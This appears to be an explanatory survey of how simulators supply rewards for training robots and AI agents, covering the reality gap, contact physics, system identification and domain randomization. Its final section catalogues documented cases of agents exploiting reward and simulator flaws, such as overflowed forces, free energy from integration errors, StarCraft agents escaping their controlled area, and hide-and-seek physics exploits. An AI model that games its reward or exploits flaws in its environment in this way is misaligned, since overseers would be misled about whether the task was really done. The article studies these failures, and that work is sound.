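# Simulators as a source of reward: fidelity, exploitation and transfer to reality

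## What does it mean for a simulator to supply the reward?

A simulator is a program that imitates part of the world by computing the consequences of an agent's actions. The simulators used to develop AI agents include a physics engine in which a robot learns to walk, a copy of a website on which a software assistant practises booking flights, and a language model that plays an angry customer. The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, for each result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. When the agent trains in a simulator, the reward depends on what the simulator computes, so the agent can score well through behaviour that would fail in the real world. Roboticists have worried about this since the early 1990s. It now also matters to companies that train language models, because they buy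 and build simulators for their agents.

### A robot arm and a cup

Suppose engineers train a robot arm to pick up a cup in a physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. At each step the program holds a *state*, s: the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the cup, and whatever else it needs to compute the next step. The arm takes an action, a, such as closing its fingers a little. The *transition* rule, s′ ~ T(s, a), then produces the next state, s′. The ~ means that s′ may be partly random, so the same grip sometimes holds and sometimes slips. The *reward*, r = R(s, a), is the number that the setup assigns to the step, perhaps one point whenever the cup is clear of the table. The arm chooses its actions according to a rule called its *policy*, π(a | s). In practice the policy is a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it.

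One step's reward is a poor guide, since the arm has to reach for the cup before it can earn anything. Training therefore aims at *value*, the total reward that a policy collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E stands for the average over chance. The *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. It also sets the effective *horizon*, the number of steps over which consequences count, to 1/(1 − γ).

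In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a Franka arm, a common research robot, to lift a block of 2 by 2 by 3 centimetres. Their discount factor of 0.97 gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps, or less than two seconds at 50 milliseconds per step. A reward five seconds away kept about a twentieth of its weight. They ran 1,024 copies of the scene in parallel for a total of five million steps, which would take a single real arm almost three days of continuous operation. The training took ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the policy then lifted the real block in 12 out of 12 trials.

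That policy worked from small camera images, which the simulator also had to render. The task is easier when the policy receives exact coordinates. On a similar task in another simulator, *ManiSkill3* (2024) reports nearly 100% success after about one minute of training when the policy receives the simulator's state directly, and after about ten minutes when it works from images.

In the code, the simulator supplies the reward directly. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard interface between simulators and training algorithms, in which the algorithm passes an action to a function called "step" and the function returns the next observation and the reward. The way the program records the end of an episode can also affect behaviour. If a simulated race treats the finish line as the end of the task, a crash just beyond the line doesn't reduce the car's reward.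 If the program treats the finish as a time limit instead, the training algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the car would have received by driving on, so the best policy is more careful.

### What simulators stand in for

Physics engines are the oldest kind of simulator discussed here. Newer simulators imitate software such as shops, inboxes and office systems, and an agent clicks and types in them as it would in the originals. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, call reinforcement learning environments central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments within a year. Smaller firms supply this market. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports on one San Francisco startup that builds simulated jobs for AI agents.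 Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) is a set of practice worlds for computer-use agents that evolve along with the models they train. Its makers prioritize the fidelity of each world over the number of worlds.

The remaining family of simulators imitates people. Almost all the uncertainty an airline's service agent faces comes from the passenger rather than from physics, so its developers need a simulated passenger that can respond to it. Early user simulators followed scripts. Now a language model usually simulates the user, or the patient in medical applications.

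Any of these can be a *world model*, which is a simulator learned from data rather than written by hand. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) defines one as a triple (T̂, R̂, Ĝ) of learned transitions, a learned reward, and a learned distribution of the tasks an agent will meet, where the hats mark estimates. For the cup, a video model would predict the next camera frames from the arm's commands, and a second model would rate the resulting clip as success or failure. For imitated software, a model can generate the screens. A language model playing a customer is already a learned transition rule, since it produces what the agent must respond to next.

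For some tasks, the simulator is the real thing rather than a stand-in. Go consists of its rules, so a program that applies them correctly is the game. Difficulties arise when a simulator can behave differently from what it represents.

### Why the score comes from a program

Training an agent in the real world is often too slow or too expensive. Yang's examples include machine-learning engineering, where a single action (training a model) can take days, and laboratory science, where checking a result can take months. Safety is another reason to use a simulator, even where actions are quick and cheap. An agent that learns by trial and error on a live bank account will at some point move somebody's money by mistake. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) add in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a simulator can replay exactly the same trial for two competing algorithms, which a physical robot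 cannot do.

Many tasks also come with no automatic score. A physics engine stores the cup's coordinates and can check at every step whether the cup has left the table, but in a laboratory somebody has to measure the cup's position. For a different task, in which an arm pushes a foam yoga block into place, Zakka and colleagues put a printed marker on each face of the block and tracked it with four cameras. Tasks involving people are harder to score because the developer learns the outcome that matters, such as a customer's satisfaction, late or never, and has to train a substitute score that predicts it.

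A simulator makes a reward easy to calculate, but somebody still has to decide what the reward should be. Zakka and colleagues argue that this decision "cannot be easily automated" because what a robot should do depends on human preference.

### Wrong consequences and wrong scores

If the arm earns full marks in the simulator and then drops cups in a kitchen, one possible cause is a fault in T. The simulated fingers held a cup that real fingers would have let slip. The other possible cause is a fault in R. The simulator got the motion right, but the scoring rule gave a point for any cup above table height, so the arm learned to flick cups into the air.

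The block-lifting experiment contains a harmless instance of each. To save computing time, Zakka and colleagues switched off every collision except those between the fingers and the block, so the simulated hand can pass through the tabletop. Success in the simulator meant raising the block to 17 centimetres, while on the real table it meant a stable grasp and a lift of at least 10 centimetres. The real-world result of 12 out of 12 is good, but it does not measure quite the same thing as the simulated success rate.

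The distinction matters because the two faults affect a policy's value differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a standard formula for that value, which multiplies the reward for each state-action pair by the (discounted) number of times the policy reaches that pair, then adds up the results. A wrong reward directly changes some of the terms in this sum, while a wrong transition changes where the policy goes, and hence how often it reaches every later state, so its effect is harder to trace. The paper calls problems with a faulty reward *reward hacking* and problems with faulty transitions *model exploitation*, and it proves that some guarantees for the first do not hold for the second. A later section covers the simulation lemma, a theorem about how much value a policy can lose because of a faulty transition rule.

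With a learned world model, both the simulated outcome and the judgment of whether the task succeeded are estimates. If a video model wrongly shows a cup rising and a second model correctly detects the rise in the video, the policy is rewarded for an action that would not have lifted a real cup.

### The reality gap

The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of a near certainty that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested that warning in *Noise and the reality gap*, an early paper to call the problem by the name still used today. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot less than six centimetres across. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, built a simulation from the measurements, and used artificial evolution to produce neural networks that steered the simulated robot around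 obstacles or towards a lamp. Then they loaded the networks onto the real robot.

Jakobi and colleagues ran the simulation with three levels of noise, the random error in sensors and motors: none, as much as they had observed on the real robot, and double that amount. They marked, out of ten, how closely real behaviour matched simulated behaviour. The average marks were 6.2, 8 and 6.8 for obstacle avoidance, and 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4 for light-seeking. Realistic noise scored highest on both tasks. There were only five evolutionary runs in each condition, and the marks were the experimenters' subjective judgements, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact marks. Still, the outcome Brooks had thought nearly certain did not occur with this simple robot. The experimenters doubted that their method would extend to more complex interactions with the world.

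Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, were no more hopeful about simulators themselves. They had tried several physics engines, but none was notably more accurate, and they found a gap between simulation and reality with all of them.

Later usage distinguishes two gaps. Aljalbout and colleagues use *reality gap* for the difference between the simulated and real environments, both in how things move and in what the sensors pick up. The *performance gap*, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, is the difference in one policy's results between the two environments, and is what most people mean by a sim-to-real gap. One gap can be large while the other is small. An inaccurate simulator may do no harm to a policy that grips firmly and moves slowly, while a small error in friction can ruin one that depends on a delicate touch.

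### Training and grading

A simulator can be used to train a policy or to grade a finished one, and the simulator needs different qualities for each. In training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the policy and changes it to increase the reward. This is a search for the π with the highest J_sim(π), and it can find any simulator error that raises the reward, which is the problem of simulator exploitation. In grading, the policy is fixed and the tester wants to learn about J_real(π). Often the tester needs only *rank agreement*, meaning that the simulator puts policies in the same order as reality does. A physics engine that makes every surface slightly too slippery may lower every policy's score and still rank the best one first. An engine that is accurate except for a rare bug may grade ordinary policies accurately but still be bad for training, because training can lead the policy to the bug.

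These uses overlap slightly. For the yoga-block task, Zakka and colleagues saved versions of the policy during training and deployed the one with the highest success rate in the simulator. It succeeded in about 86% of 35 real trials. Choosing a version by its simulator score is itself a weak form of training, and it favours versions whose scores the simulator's errors inflate.

### Solving a simulator or using it as a proxy

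Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that their field conflates two aims of work in simulation. An engineer who has a model of a planned wastewater plant and wants the best controller for that model is solving a simulator. A researcher who wants to know how well an algorithm would learn in a working plant is using the simulator as a proxy for deployment. In deployment there is only one plant, every mistake during learning has real consequences, and the plant can't be reset to an earlier state.

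Simulators let a learning algorithm do things that deployment does not, such as run a thousand copies of the environment in parallel, return to any chosen state, or try the same action twice from the same position. Vandergrift and colleagues consider this legitimate when the goal is to solve the simulator, but a kind of inadvertent cheating when the simulator is used as a proxy. Their main example is PQN, a learning algorithm that its developers advertised for its speed and ran with up to 1,024 copies of a game at once. When Vandergrift and colleagues ran it on a small arcade game with one copy instead of 128, it was much slower. It also performed worse until they adjusted how much play it gathered between updates.

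How to judge a run also depends on the aim. In another of their experiments, an agent's score rises and then falls as learning continues. The run is a success if the aim is to solve the simulator, since one can keep the best version of the agent. But if the run is meant to forecast learning in deployment, it counts as a failure because the agent got worse at its job.

Vandergrift and colleagues grant that context makes the aim plain in some work, such as the control of a simulated fusion reactor. But they give a good counterexample in Dreamer, a system that learned to play Minecraft. Its developers suggested that the ability could help robots learn in the real world, but they trained it on 64 copies of the game.

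The cup-lifting arm is an example of a third use of simulators, which Vandergrift and colleagues set aside as sim-to-real. Its makers train it in a simulator that should resemble the real table, then deploy the finished policy. Training the block-lifting policy on 1,024 copies was legitimate for this purpose, since the policy had stopped learning before it handled a real block. But the ten-minute training time doesn't show how fast an arm could learn in a kitchen with one cup. There the same five million steps would take most of three days, and the experience with PQN suggests that they might not be enough.

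## What do physics simulators leave out, and how is the gap to real robots narrowed?

The physics engine calculates hundreds of times per simulated second which bodies touch, what forces act between them, and where everything will be a few milliseconds later. These calculations determine whether the simulated arm keeps hold of its cup. Most engines treat the fingers and the cup as rigid bodies, which never bend or dent. Contact is the hardest part to compute, and different engines make different errors in computing it. Engines also leave out much of what happens in a real robot's motors, wiring and cameras.

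### One time step

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, divide the step into collision detection, the computation of contact forces, and integration. The engine first looks for pairs of shapes that touch or overlap. It usually compares simplified shapes, because detailed ones take too long. It then computes the velocity that every joint and object would have if nothing touched:

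v_free = v + M⁻¹(τ − b)Δt

Here v is the current velocity, M the inertia, τ the motor torques, b the combined effect of gravity and rotation, and Δt the length of the step. Next the engine adds the effect of the contacts and moves everything to its new position q:

v_next = v_free + M⁻¹Jᵀλ

q_next = q + v_next Δt

λ is the set of contact impulses (force multiplied by time), and J translates between contact points and joints.

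The hard part is finding λ. A surface can push but not pull, and it stops pushing once the bodies separate. If λ_N is the push at right angles to the surface and c_N is the speed of separation, then λ_N ≥ 0, c_N ≥ 0 and λ_N·c_N = 0. Friction, λ_T, can't exceed the push times the friction coefficient μ, so ‖λ_T‖ ≤ μλ_N. When a body slides, friction opposes the sliding as strongly as that limit allows. When a five-fingered hand grips a cup, these conditions must hold at every contact at once, and each contact affects the others. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so most engines solve an easier one.

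Bullet and PhysX, two widely used engines, replace the circular limit on friction with a polygon, typically a square. This biases friction towards the corners of the square, so it can act in slightly the wrong direction. MuJoCo and Drake keep the circle but let a surface push on a sliding object before the two touch. The gap between them is Δt·μ times the sliding speed. With a time step Δt of 2 milliseconds, a friction coefficient μ of 1 and a speed of half a metre per second, the object hovers a millimetre above the surface.

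The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation justifies soft contacts on the ground that all real materials deform. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo sets the amount of softness to make the equations easier to solve, without reference to any material. These points can both be true. Real fingertips are soft, but there is no particular reason to expect a default setting to match their softness unless somebody measures it.

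Simulators can also introduce error by cutting calculations short to save time. Bullet's solver can stop after a fixed number of iterations and return an unfinished answer, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021). This affects gripping more than walking, because a grip involves many lasting contacts at once and the object weighs far less than the hand. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, describes a test in which a simulated arm with 35 joints held a capsule. The longest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand differed between engines by a factor of 500. MuJoCo worked with the longest time step, but its own developers ran the test.

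### Motors, delays and sensors

Engines also simplify everything between a policy's command and the robot's movement. In MuJoCo's standard motor model, force is a fixed multiple of the command plus terms for the joint's position and speed. Real motors lose torque when the battery voltage drops, and their gears have play. Aljalbout and colleagues add that the manufacturer's firmware, which engineers often can't inspect, may filter or cap the commands. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) lists other omissions, including the effect of heat on motors and the softness of some robots' feet.

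Commands also take time to reach a robot's joints. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, estimated a delay of 7.5 milliseconds on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its low-level controller runs 400 times a second, so the joints respond to a command three cycles old.

Simulated sensor readings are too clean. Many simulators add the same amount of random noise to every reading, whereas a real depth camera's readings get noisier with distance and lose pixels along the edges of objects. Simple renderers also assume an ideal camera with no lens flare, which is why depth images usually transfer better than colour images. Another common way to narrow the gap is to train a policy on the simulator's exact state, then train a second policy to copy it using only cameras and joint sensors. Abuelsamen reports that 23 of 113 robot-hand methods do this.

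### Fitting the simulator to the robot

The most direct remedy is to measure the robot and correct the simulator, which engineers call *system identification*. Bjelonic and colleagues hang the robot in the air and make its joints swing at gradually rising frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they replay the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies, each with different physical parameters p, and score each copy by its average squared error in joint position:

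ℓ(p) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖q_real,i − q_sim,i(p)‖²

The sum runs over the k recorded moments. An evolutionary search draws new parameters near the best ones found so far and repeats the comparison. A robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The fit can go wrong if engineers fit too many parameters. Multiplying the inertia, the damping and the controller's gains by the same number leaves the motion unchanged, so recordings of the motion can't determine all three. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore keep the gains fixed. The fit only requires the simulated leg to move like the real one, so the fitted values can still differ from what a bench test would suggest. On Tytan, another four-legged robot, the search gave one hip joint about four times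 the inertia expected from its rotor and firmware.

With these parameters, Bjelonic and colleagues trained walking policies without varying the robot's own dynamics, but still varied ground friction and added random pushes. The policies worked on the real robots without further training and cut ANYmal's energy use per unit of weight and distance by 32% compared with earlier methods. Some of that reduction may come from the reward, which counted electrical and mechanical losses directly.

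In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) recorded a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, moving on the ground with a 4.7-kilogram load, because tests on a robot hanging in the air reveal little about its trunk. They fitted the trunk's mass, centre of mass and inertia, along with the limits of the robot's motors. They compared simulation and reality over clips of varying length, because slow errors are hard to see in short clips, and in long clips the two drift apart whatever the parameters. In a second round, they chose the commands for which a small change in the parameters would alter the motion most. With the resulting model, the robot missed its target by 3.6 centimetres in an 85-centimetre forward jump.

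Engineers now fit models of humanoids the same way. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) reports fitting 60 motor and joint parameters on a real Booster K1 humanoid. The fitted model predicted new recordings better than the nominal one. Better prediction doesn't guarantee a better policy, and Abuelsamen found only one result for hands that connected prediction accuracy to policy performance. In that experiment, the policy trained on the most accurate fitted model grasped the object in 8 of 10 attempts, and the one trained on the least accurate model in none.

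### Training on many simulators at once

If engineers can't measure a parameter, they can train the policy on a range of values. This is *domain randomization*. Let ξ stand for a set of physical parameters, such as friction, mass and delay, and let J_ξ(π) be the value of policy π in a simulator with those parameters. Training then looks for the policy with the best average:

π* = arg max_π E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J_ξ(π) ]

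The engineers choose the distribution p(ξ), and the simulator draws a new ξ from it for each episode. Jakobi and colleagues used an early, related method in 1995 when they added noise to a simulation of the Khepera robot.

Optimizing the average makes a policy more robust to unknown parameters but can make it less suited to any one robot. Suppose a robot must jump a set distance with a load of unknown weight. A policy trained on one weight can learn the right push for it, but the robot will miss if the real weight is different. A policy trained on many weights must use a push that works tolerably for all of them, unless it can sense the load from the robot's movements. On the real robot, it can never beat the best policy for that robot's true ξ. Randomization is also limited to what the simulator has parameters for, so varying the friction in an engine that models feet as rigid won't simulate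 soft ones.

Sobanbabu and colleagues measured errors on real robots using a wide range of randomization, a narrow range, and the narrow range combined with fitted parameters. Errors are relative to the narrow range with the standard model, which is set to 1.00.

| Task | Wide range | Fitted parameters | Fitted, with chosen commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump (Go2) | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump (Go2) | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
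| Following speed commands (Go2) | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following tilt commands (Go2) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Following speed commands (G1 humanoid) | 1.10 | 0.87 | not tested |

The wide range did worse on four of the five tasks, and much worse on the jumps, where precision matters most. On the humanoid, the gap was 0.10, only somewhat larger than the reported variation of about 0.065 in each score. The wide range helped with tilt commands, where the first round of fitting gained little. Sobanbabu and colleagues think the first recordings probably contained too little information about the parameters that govern tilting.

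Randomization became well known through work on robot hands. In 2018 OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to turn a cube to a requested orientation, counting a turn as successful if it came within 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. Training took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics cards. In Isaac Gym, a later simulator, training on a reproduction of the simulated task took under an hour on one card. DeXtreme, a later robot hand project, adjusted the randomization ranges during training, widening each range when the policy performed well at its edge and narrowing it when the policy didn't.

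Abuelsamen considers randomization the least disciplined part of the usual method. In one project, the released code used a joint noise range four times wider than the paper described. In another, the paper described random disturbing forces, but the released code set them to zero.

### Learning the remaining error

Some simulator errors can't easily be corrected by adjusting a parameter. Engineers can instead train a neural network on recordings from the real robot and add it to the simulator. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues trained an *actuator network* for the ANYmal robot, using data from torque sensors in the joints to model how the motors respond. The robot's manufacturer still maintains a version trained on more data. Bjelonic and colleagues present their fitted parameters as a replacement that needs no torque sensors.

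A *residual model* is a learned correction added to an existing simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one for fast drones, in which a standard model computes the airflow over the rotors and a network predicts the forces that the standard model misses. Drone-racing policies that beat human champions are one of the best-known successes of training in simulation.

Instead of correcting the predicted outcome, He, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, correct the action. They first train a G1 humanoid in simulation to imitate human movements, run the policy on the robot, and record what happens. A second network, π^Δ, then learns to adjust each command so that the simulated robot ends up where the real one did:

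s_next = f_sim(s, a + π^Δ(s, a))

If the simulated motors are too strong, the network learns to weaken the leg commands, so the simulated robot fails to jump, as the real one did. He et al. then freeze the network, train the policy further in the corrected simulator, and remove the network before putting the policy back on the real robot.

The main comparison used one simulator for training and another in place of reality. Over a quarter of a second of replayed motion, the action correction made almost no difference. After a full second, small errors in each step had built up, and the uncorrected simulator was off by 81 millimetres on average. System identification reduced this only to 78, while the action correction reduced it to 38. A network that corrected the predicted state directly also replayed motion fairly well, with an error of 68 millimetres, but policies trained with it completed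 only two thirds of the hardest movements, while those trained with the action correction completed all of them.

Collecting the data on real hardware was harder. The full correction needed more than 400 recorded clips, the movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke. He et al. settled for correcting only four ankle joints.

### Rebuilding the scene

A simulator must also model the robot's surroundings. Software can reconstruct the shape of a room from photographs taken at several angles, and some newer methods estimate an object's shape from a single image. Other methods generate realistic views of the scene from new camera positions. A usable simulation must also specify which parts move and how, such as which panel is a drawer and how far it slides. Aljalbout and colleagues report that methods for inferring this from video still fall well short of reality. Weight and friction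 are even harder to infer, because a photograph of a closed box shows little about either.

For navigation, a simulator that captures the shape and appearance of a space provides much of what a robot needs. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained robots in scans of more than 1,000 real interiors, then tested one in a building outside that set. They used the experiment to challenge the assumption that a more faithful simulator gives better transfer, which underlies most of the work above.

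### When a cruder simulator transfers better

Truong and colleagues trained policies in two ways for a legged robot that had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera and a sensor for its own position. Once a second, the policy chose a forward, sideways and turning speed. In the *dynamic* version, a controller turned each choice into joint torques, and the engine computed the physics of the legs 240 times a second. In the *kinematic* version, the simulator had no leg physics and moved the robot to where the chosen speed would take it, or left it in place if it would hit something.

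One study compared two ways of training policies for three simulated four-legged robots (A1, Aliengo and Spot) in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. Kinematic training left out the full physics of the legs, while dynamic training included it. The kinematic policies did better overall, even in tests with full leg physics. In one such test, A1 policies trained in iGibson reached the goal 62% of the time after kinematic training and 24% after dynamic training.

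The real trials used only Spot, in a 325-square-metre office lobby. Each condition had 15 runs, with three separately trained policies each tested on five routes. The kinematic policies reached the goal every time. The dynamic policies succeeded in 40% of runs when trained in Habitat and 67% when trained in iGibson. The Habitat dynamic policies used an average of 108 commands per run, compared with 26 for the kinematic policies, and came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle 41 times, compared with 3.

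Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The kinematic simulator was much faster, so in one comparison its policies trained for 500 million steps, against 50 million for the dynamic policies, in less than half the time. The dynamic policies also adapted to faults in the simulated legs, which became unstable at speed. The policies therefore learned to move slowly, although the real Spot is steady. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributed, because no dynamic policy was trained for 500 million steps.

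The higher-fidelity dynamic simulator used a different walking controller from Spot's, which Boston Dynamics does not publish, so much of the simulator's extra detail did not match the real robot. The kinematic simulator did not model walking, which Spot's own controller handled in the trials. Truong and colleagues added realism by modelling how Spot responds to the policy's commands. They took 6,000 measurements of the difference between the speed they commanded and the speed Spot reached, and trained with random errors of that size. The score for path efficiency, which compares each route with the shortest possible one, rose from about 83% to 89%.

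Sobanbabu and colleagues found something similar with motors. Compared with modeling the motors as ideal, a model in which torque levels off at a separate limit for each type of motor cut the error in the forward jump by 45%. Scaling all torques by a constant increased the error by 30%. A single limit shared by all motors helped the forward jump but made the turning jump worse. Adding a detail can therefore do more harm than leaving it out if the detail is wrong about something the task depends on.

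Fidelity matters in the quantities the policy controls and the events that decide whether the task succeeds. Le Lidec and colleagues found that the choice of contact model hardly affected how well a four-legged robot kept to its speed on flat ground, but some models diverged on rough, slippery ground. Zakka and colleagues' block-lifting policy transferred even though the simulated hand could pass through the table, because the task depended on the contact between fingers and block. Truong and colleagues accept that walking controllers and dexterous hands can't learn from a kinematic simulator, because their tasks are entirely about contact.

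Researchers have little evidence about which simulator errors matter for robot hands. Abuelsamen found no study that reported how far a gripping fingertip sinks into the object in simulation, although that depth depends on a chosen stiffness value. DeXtreme offers four possible reasons for its hand's weaker performance in reality, including a faulty thumb, but tests none of them separately. When researchers have traced a failure to its cause, the cause has usually been in the sensing or the motors. Many groups now train hands from human demonstrations instead of in simulation. In Abuelsamen's survey, 22 of the 34 methods from 2025 and 8 of the 13 from 2026 learn from demonstrations.

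## How do agents exploit a simulator's errors?

Training tends to favour policies that benefit from a simulator's errors, even when those errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. The algorithm keeps whichever policy scores best, and that policy usually scores well partly because it is good and partly because the errors raised its score.

### Choosing the top scorer

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate policies whose true values, V, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator gives each policy a score U = V + X. The error X is independent of V and has the same distribution, so it averages zero. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top policy scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Its expected true value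 is lower:

E[V | U] = U · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

Here σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. They are equal, so half of the top policy's score, about 2.3, is its true value, and the other half is error. Choosing this policy is still better than choosing at random, which would yield 0 on average, but the policy with the highest true value among the 1,000 would be worth about 3.2.

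If the simulator's errors are twice as large, the top score rises to about 7.2, while the winning policy's true value falls to about 1.4. A longer search also widens the gap between score and true value. With a million candidates and the original errors, the winner scores about 6.9, but its true value is 3.4.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes a smaller example from Smith and Winkler, who introduced the term in 2006. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85.

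Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for domain randomization. Let Ĵ_n(π) be a policy's average value over n simulators with randomly drawn parameters, and J(π) its average over all possible draws. Then:

E[ max_π Ĵ_n(π) ] ≥ max_π J(π)

In any draw of n simulators, the top score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy, because that policy is one of the candidates. The same is therefore true on average across draws. Muratore and colleagues call the average difference the *simulation optimization bias* and show that it never grows as n increases. But the argument depends on treating the real robot as one more draw from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover physics that every simulator omits.

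Training is also more efficient at finding errors than this example suggests, because it makes small changes to a policy and keeps the ones that raise the score, rather than choosing from a fixed list. If a slight twitch gains a little undeserved reward, the next version can twitch harder.

### When a few errors are very large

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 policies also trigger a bug worth 10 points, regardless of how good they are. One of those ten will almost certainly win, with a score of about 12.2 and a true value of about 1.1, half that of the winner without the bug. If only one policy triggers the bug, that policy wins and its expected true value is 0, the same as a policy picked at random. Subtracting a constant from every score would bring the average error back to zero but wouldn't change the winner.

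*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are not vanishingly rare, and the true values have a sufficiently lighter one, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

When a simulator's errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score mostly indicates a large error. As the required score t rises, the policies that reach it therefore become no better on average than the whole population. When the errors are normally distributed, a higher score always indicates a better policy, though the improvement is smaller than it appears.

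The theorem assumes that errors are independent of true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that without independence, the true value of the selected options can fall without limit, even when the error averages zero at every level of true value. That can happen only if some of the largest errors raise the scores of very bad options. Simulators sometimes contain such errors, because extreme behaviour is often both bad in reality and hard to compute.

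### Free energy

In 1997, Robert Feldt used artificial evolution to design a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions that seemed nearly perfect appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number representing it became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The program therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to a controller that would have destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

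*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects this and 31 other first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. It is a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so it shows how exploitation happens but not how often.

Several depend on the way a physics engine divides time into steps. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and rewarded them for swimming. His simulator used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. That works well for slow movement, but errors build up when something moves quickly. For a weight on a spring, the simplest version of the method multiplies the energy at every step by

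1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is how fast the weight oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. At ωΔt = 0.01 the weight gains a hundredth of a percent per step, which is easy to miss. At ωΔt = 0.5 it gains 25%. Sims's creatures weren't simple springs, but some of them evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly and gained free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A later experiment with soft robots had a related flaw. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, which gave the robots enough energy to vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the time-step calculation.

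Modern engines still make errors of this kind, but the errors don't always help the policy. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that PhysX sometimes reported an overlap of about two centimetres between an object and the thin wall of its container when the two weren't touching. The engine removed the supposed overlap in a single four-millisecond step, which in one case threw a correctly placed can out of a basket at 22 metres per second. On five tasks with containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included an event like this.

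### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Sims also had trouble on land, where he rewarded creatures for their average speed. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. The fault was in the reward rather than the physics, since a tall object does pick up speed as it falls.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2020 collection, collects 26 accounts from across machine learning and separates these two kinds of case. In the first, the agent stays within the intended rules of its environment, but the reward measures the wrong thing. In the second, the reward may be right, but the environment allows something it shouldn't. This is roughly the distinction between a fault in R and a fault in T.

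Agents exploited both a flawed reward and a flaw in the training setup in the same benchmark, in which teams of agents fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, but some enemies had shields that recovered over time. The agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of finishing the enemy off. In other experiments the designers didn't use this reward, and scores rose as hoped. But the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them, so that the game's own, fairly competent software took over and fought the battle for them.

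In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, the simulator let agents apply a force to move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. The hiders exploited a fault in the contact calculation to push ramps through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't use them.

A learned world model can contain errors that nobody programmed. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. In early runs the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The agent had access to the network's internal state as well as the picture, which probably made it easier for the agent to steer the network into states where its predictions were wrong.

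It isn't always clear whether a flaw is in the reward or the simulator. The StarCraft designers stopped agents from leaving the battle by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the designers had penalized leaving instead, the case would count as a flawed reward. In the earlier collection, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a flawed reward, although the fault was in the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. An engineer has to decide which part to repair, and sometimes repairing either would work.

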